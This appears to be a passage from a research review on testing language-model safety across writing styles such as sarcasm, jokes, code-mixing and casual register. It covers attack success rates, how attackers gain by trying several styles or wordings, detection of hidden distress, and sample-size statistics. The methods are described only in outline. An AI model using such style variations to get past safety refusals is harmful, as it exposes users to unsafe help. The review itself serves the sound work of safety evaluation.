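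Understanding sarcasm can even raise the risk from harmful requests, because a model that understands a sarcastic request can help with it. A model that takes the request literally may answer the wrong question and do no harm, as happened with some open models in MLCommons' pilot study of images. This problem would follow from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's argument about mismatched generalisation if a model learned to understand sarcasm but not to refuse harmful requests made sarcastically.

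Comprehension therefore seems necessary for handling some jokes well, but not sufficient, because a model also has to apply a sensible standard to what it has understood. None of these studies measured both abilities on the same joking requests, so we can't tell how much of any failure comes from poor comprehension and how much from a poor standard. They also don't show that sarcasm makes requests more dangerous. The closest measurement is for passive-aggressive requests, which had the lowest ASR of Panda and Rai's eleven tones on one set of prompts, though the doubts about that study's results by tone apply here too.

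### Jokes that hide distress

The strongest reason to care whether models understand humour may be the risk of misreading users in distress, more than the risk of answering harmful requests. Someone who jokes about wanting to disappear might be exaggerating after a bad day at work, or might find a joke easier than asking for help. A model that always jokes back could miss someone in danger, though taking every such joke literally would be tiresome.

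*FigSIM* (Chen, Carrotte and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in 1,049 memes, most of them ironic or sarcastic, from a Reddit forum devoted to jokes about suicide. Annotators, including a psychologist who specialises in youth suicide prevention, labelled the severity of what each meme expressed, using categories based on a clinical scale. The researchers ran three moderation tools on the memes. The table shows how often each tool flagged a meme specifically for suicide or self-harm.

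| What the meme expresses | Azure | OpenAI | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the severity categories | 30.4% | 14.3% | 30.4% |
| A wish to be dead | 27.1% | 24.3% | 31.2% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 61.9% | 47.5% | 38.6% |
| Planning | 56.0% | 49.7% | 50.9% |
| An attempt | 66.1% | 57.5% | 42.8% |

The tools flagged the more severe memes more often, but Azure and Llama Guard 3 barely distinguished memes that expressed a wish to be dead from memes that expressed no suicidality. Among memes of the same severity, Azure tended to give lower risk scores to those that used irony, metaphor or wordplay than to literal ones.

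General-purpose models did better at judging severity but had a similar bias. Gemini 3 Pro had the best macro-F1, at 71.6%, but tended to underestimate the most severe cases. It did so more often when the meme was figurative, even when it had correctly identified the figurative language. This is some of the best evidence that a model can recognise irony and still misjudge how serious a message is.

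The memes come from a single forum, and only 146 of them contain no figurative language, so the comparison with literal memes rests on a small group. Chen and colleagues warn that the labels are not clinical judgements about the people who made the memes. Flagging a meme isn't necessarily the right response, because some people use dark humour to cope. A chatbot, unlike a moderation tool, can ask the person how they are.

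Two studies that are not about humour suggest that models have difficulty with indirect language in general. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, tested eight models on 1,308 cases of implied suicidal thoughts and found that the models struggled both to detect them and to respond supportively. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) used simulated conversations, in which models' replies improved matters in 68.0% of the depression scenarios but only 34.8% of the psychosis ones. The paper suggests that this is because people in the depression scenarios named their symptoms, while the signs of psychosis were indirect. That is plausible, but the two conditions differ in many other ways.

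The link between joking and risk in real people is also uncertain. *Do humour styles moderate the association between hopelessness and suicide ideation?* describes the subject as understudied and cites research on college students in which self-defeating humour partly accounted for the connection between dwelling on problems and suicidal thoughts. Developers therefore have a reason to take self-mockery seriously, but a model can't tell from this finding which of the many people who joke about themselves are in trouble.

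Even plain statements of distress are rare in tests of health chatbots. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that self-harm and suicidal thoughts together made up less than 0.7% of the queries in the benchmarks it examined. Only nine of the 73 queries about suicidal thoughts came from conversational benchmarks, where a model could ask what a joke meant.

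## How often people write this way, and how scores across styles should be combined

A small ASR gap in a common style may cause more unsafe replies than a large gap in a rare one, so the weight an untested style deserves depends partly on how often people write that way. There appears to be no published figure for how often people use sarcasm, joking or mixed register.

### What usage studies have measured

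In the largest recent study of tone, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to classify 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. It labelled 81.5% of them blunt, 11.6% neutral, 5.6% polite, 0.9% rude and 0.4% deferential. None of the study's 17 measures covers humour, sarcasm or mixed register. A sarcastic message can also be blunt, so the 81.5% isn't the share of plain, literal requests. Before sharing the data, Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies (fewer than 5%), and these conversations probably included many of the requests that safety benchmarks imitate.

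*How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) labels 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users chose to share. It has no category for joking or sarcasm, but its results show how much ordinary requests differ from benchmark prompts. Only 28.0% of the 2025 requests used an imperative, whereas all 440 base prompts in SORRY-Bench are commands. About one request in six was a sentence fragment or pasted text with no instruction. A benchmark builder who chose styles only by frequency might therefore add fragments long before jokes. However, more than half of the 2025 prompts continued an existing conversation, where fragments come naturally. People may also be more likely to share conversations that amused them.

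The closest figures for playfulness come from OpenAI. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI classed 49% of consumer ChatGPT messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. Euronews (2025) describes the 11% as "personal reflection, exploration and play". United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts games and role-play at 0.4% of messages. But these categories describe what people are doing, not their tone, so they don't show how often someone jokes while asking about, for example, a tax form.

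The mix of styles also depends on the product, so one set of weights could not suit both workplace assistants and companion chatbots. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) found that a little over 2% of prompts to Microsoft's workplace assistant were informal exchange or entertainment. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that users of companion chatbots mostly make light-hearted small talk.

How people write to chatbots also changes over time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for *How People Use ChatGPT*. Over three years, the share in which users mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth. One of the researchers read 400 of these conversations and found that nearly all also contained a request. A test that treats emotional talk and requests separately would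 therefore miss how these people write.

Of these styles, only code-mixing has been measured directly. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) had 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use four languages, hold two short conversations with a chatbot. Only 1.6% to 3.2% of messages mixed languages, because the students usually switched languages between messages. The result from this small group can't be assumed to hold for Bangladesh or Nigeria. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's collection is much larger, but it can't give a reliable rate because their language detector often misidentifies mixed text and Hindi or Urdu written in Latin letters.

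The surveys in Moore's *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* (2026) and Cawley's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (2026) count people, not messages. Cawley's reports that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted one. Moore's figure for politeness is 70%, but only 10.9% of the 2025 requests in Šekrst and Karlić's sample contained any marker of it. A survey showing that most people joke with chatbots would likewise be little help in estimating how many messages are jokes.

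Conversations between people are also a poor substitute. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher on politeness and formality than messages to AI assistants.

Researchers could estimate how common sarcasm is by labelling it in existing chat logs, but because sarcasm is rare, even a low false-positive rate would greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose 1% of messages are sarcastic, and a classifier catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of sincere messages. It would label 5.75% of all messages sarcastic (0.8% correctly and 4.95% incorrectly), almost six times the true share.

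### Average, worst style and spread

Even with perfect usage figures, researchers would have to decide how to combine the scores. In this invented example, 80% of harmful requests are plain, 15% are casual and 5% are sarcastic. Model A gives unsafe replies to 2%, 6% and 10% of them. Its average weighted by use is:

0.80 × 2% + 0.15 × 6% + 0.05 × 10% = 3.0%

Model B, also invented, has the same rate in every style.

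| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 2% | 4% |
| Average weighted by use | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Worst style | 10% | 4% |
| Spread (worst minus best) | 8 points | 0 points |

The weighted average suits a company that wants to know how many unsafe replies to expect. Model A is better on that measure, provided the weights match how often the company's users write in each style.

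The worst style matters more when a regulator or company wants to protect every group of users, including people who normally write in the style a model handles badly. It also matters more when the concern is attackers, who can choose how to write. Model B is better by this measure. An attacker who tries several styles on the same request may succeed more often than even the worst single rate suggests, because only one attempt has to work. Panda and Rai's apparent any-of-eleven scoring produced such large rises for the same reason.

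The spread helps a developer see whether safety training carries over from one style to another. A large spread also means that the average could change if users start writing in different styles. But a model that gives unsafe replies to 30% of requests in every style has a spread of zero, so the spread is useful only when reported with the rate of unsafe replies.

Testing only plain requests gives Model A a score of 2%, which is 1 point below its weighted average. That difference is the sum of each style's share multiplied by its ASR gap:

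0.15 × 4 points + 0.05 × 8 points = 1.0 point

This calculation shows when leaving out a style matters for the average. If the sarcastic share could be anywhere from 0% to 5%, with plain requests making up the difference, Model A's weighted average would lie between 2.6% and 3.0%. A rough estimate of the share may be good enough for a rare style. But if the gap between the sarcastic and plain scores were 50 points instead of 8, the same uncertainty about the share could shift the average by up to 2.5 points, which is more than the plain score itself.

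Researchers can calculate a worst-style score without usage figures, but chance affects it more. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 2% in each of ten styles, and researchers test 100 independent prompts per style. The worst result would be 4% or higher about 78% of the time. Adding styles increases this effect, so a worst-style score should be reported with a confidence interval and ideally checked on new prompts.

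### From a rate to real use

Yu and colleagues recommend adjusting a benchmark's rate for how common its kinds of request are in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × in-the-wild prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real messages that are harmful requests in a given style. If 1 message in 10,000 were a sarcastic harmful request, and a model refused 90% of these, the calibrated frequency of unrefused requests would be 0.10 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100,000 messages. A service that handled 10 million messages a day would leave about 100 such requests unrefused each day.

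The formula counts every reply that isn't a refusal, including harmless ones such as a joke that deflects the request. Using the attack success rate (ASR) in place of "1 − refusal rate" would fix that. The prevalence is harder to get right because it has to cover only harmful sarcastic requests, not all sarcastic messages. People might joke more or less often when they ask for something forbidden, and studies of ordinary usage can't show which.

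Yu and colleagues also suggest borrowing safety margins from engineering and treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in real use. This caution is sensible, but an untested style can also lower the failure rate, as casual Bengali did for most models in BanglaSafe.

### Who should write the prompts

A fair test of style needs prompts that sound like real users, and models don't write these reliably. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found that simulated users were always polite and mostly formal, while human users split about evenly between formal and conversational language. Models also fail to reproduce where people use humour. In the cyberbullying conversations examined in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026), people supporting the victim used humour 5.41% of the time, compared with 0.14% in dialogues written by GPT and zero in those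 written by Grok.

The speech benchmark *ParaS2S* (2025) shows that a model can produce sarcastic requests on demand. It prompted a model for requests that read as entirely positive but could be sarcastic depending on tone of voice or context. This suits recordings, where the voice can convey the sarcasm, but someone reading only the text would have little reason to suspect it. For written tests, native speakers who use the style themselves are a better source. Other native speakers should then identify the request in each prompt, and the builders should set aside any prompts that these speakers read differently.

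Each harmful request also needs a harmless counterpart in the same style. A complete set would include a harmful and a harmless request, each in a plain and a sarcastic version. Without the harmless versions, a model that refuses sarcastic requests too often would look safer.

### Several wordings of each request

Each request needs several wordings, because one joke is too small a sample of humour. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show a good way to do this in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, although they tested knowledge, maths and tool use instead of safety. They had a model reword each question and kept questions with at least five versions that other models judged equivalent. Human annotators checked 1,072 pairs and agreed with the models' judgements on about 97% to 98%. Sarcastic versions would be harder to check, because people restate even their own sarcasm inconsistently.

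For each question, Faghih and colleagues measure the share of wordings that a model answers correctly. They use these shares to calculate the average, the chance that at least one of five wordings gets a correct answer, and the chance that all five do. A safety benchmark could use the same scores by counting safe replies instead of correct answers.

The average alone can hide whether unsafe replies are concentrated in a few requests or spread across many. A model that gives unsafe replies to every wording of 10% of requests has the same average ASR, 10%, as one that gives unsafe replies to a random 10% of the wordings of every request. But a user who tries five wordings will get at least one unsafe reply on 10% of requests from the first model and on 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of requests from the second. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, 53% of 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages changed order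 depending on whether one success in five was enough or all five had to succeed.

They also checked that changes in wording affected answers more than random variation did. Four models answered seven wordings of each question, five times per wording. In 11 of 12 comparisons, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same wording. On one set of questions, Qwen-3 8B's answers disagreed 17.2% of the time across wordings and 6.6% within a single wording. A test of sarcasm therefore needs several plain paraphrases for comparison.

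*StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares each query with an altered version of itself, and draws its queries from four sources, including StrongREJECT. Its flip rate is the share of queries whose result changes in either direction, and its degradation rate is the share of initially correct results that become wrong. If sarcasm turned 5 of 100 replies from safe to unsafe and another 5 from unsafe to safe, the ASR would stay the same but the flip rate would be 10%. A smaller version of the benchmark alters each query in only one randomly chosen way, which makes it less expensive to run but leaves fewer prompts for each kind of change.

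Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, go further by testing eleven levels of politeness, typing noise and restructured sentences. They square each change before averaging so that rises and falls don't cancel out. However, they use only 16 prompts from each of six datasets, none of which is a safety benchmark. Several of their measures also track changes in the reply's wording or the model's confidence, so a refusal that only became friendlier could count as instability. For a safety benchmark, changes between safe and unsafe replies are easier to interpret.

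### How many requests are enough

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in ASR from 2% on plain requests to 6% on sarcastic ones. They plan a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If the plain and sarcastic prompts are separate sets, the usual approximation for the number needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

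Here p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.06, which gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0016, or about 375 prompts per style. Detecting a rise from 2% to 10% would take about 135 prompts per style, and a rise from 2% to 3% about 3,800.

Researchers can often manage with fewer if they pair the prompts by writing every request in both styles. Requests that get the same verdict both times then say nothing about the direction of the change. What matters is the share that is unsafe only when sarcastic (b) and the share that is unsafe only when plain (c):

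n = 7.84 × [b + c − (b − c)²] ÷ (b − c)²

The flip rate is b + c. The saving depends on how many of the requests that fail in plain form also fail in sarcastic form.

| Plain failures that recur when sarcastic | Unsafe only when sarcastic | Unsafe only when plain | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, as chance would produce | 5.88% | 1.88% | about 375 |
| Half | 5% | 1% | about 290 |
| All | 4% | 0% | about 190 |

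Pairing cuts the total from about 750 replies to between 380 and 750, counting two replies per request. These figures are approximate, and researchers should treat them as minimums because there are so few failures. SORRY-Bench, with 440 requests in every style, is large enough to detect a 4-point gap. Panda and Rai's 200 HarmBench prompts would be enough only if nearly all the failures on plain prompts recurred in the styled versions.

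Rewording an existing request adds less information than writing a new one. Five wordings of 75 requests make 375 prompts, but a model that fails on one wording of a request is more likely to fail on the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of wordings per request and r is the correlation between their results. With five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the 375 prompts give about as much information as 125 independent ones.

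Testing more styles further increases the number of prompts needed, because each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. A benchmark that compared five styles with plain requests could limit this risk by testing each at the 1% significance level instead of 5%. It would then need about 555 unpaired prompts per style to detect the same rise from 2% to 6%. That figure doesn't account for a judge that makes more mistakes on some styles than on others.
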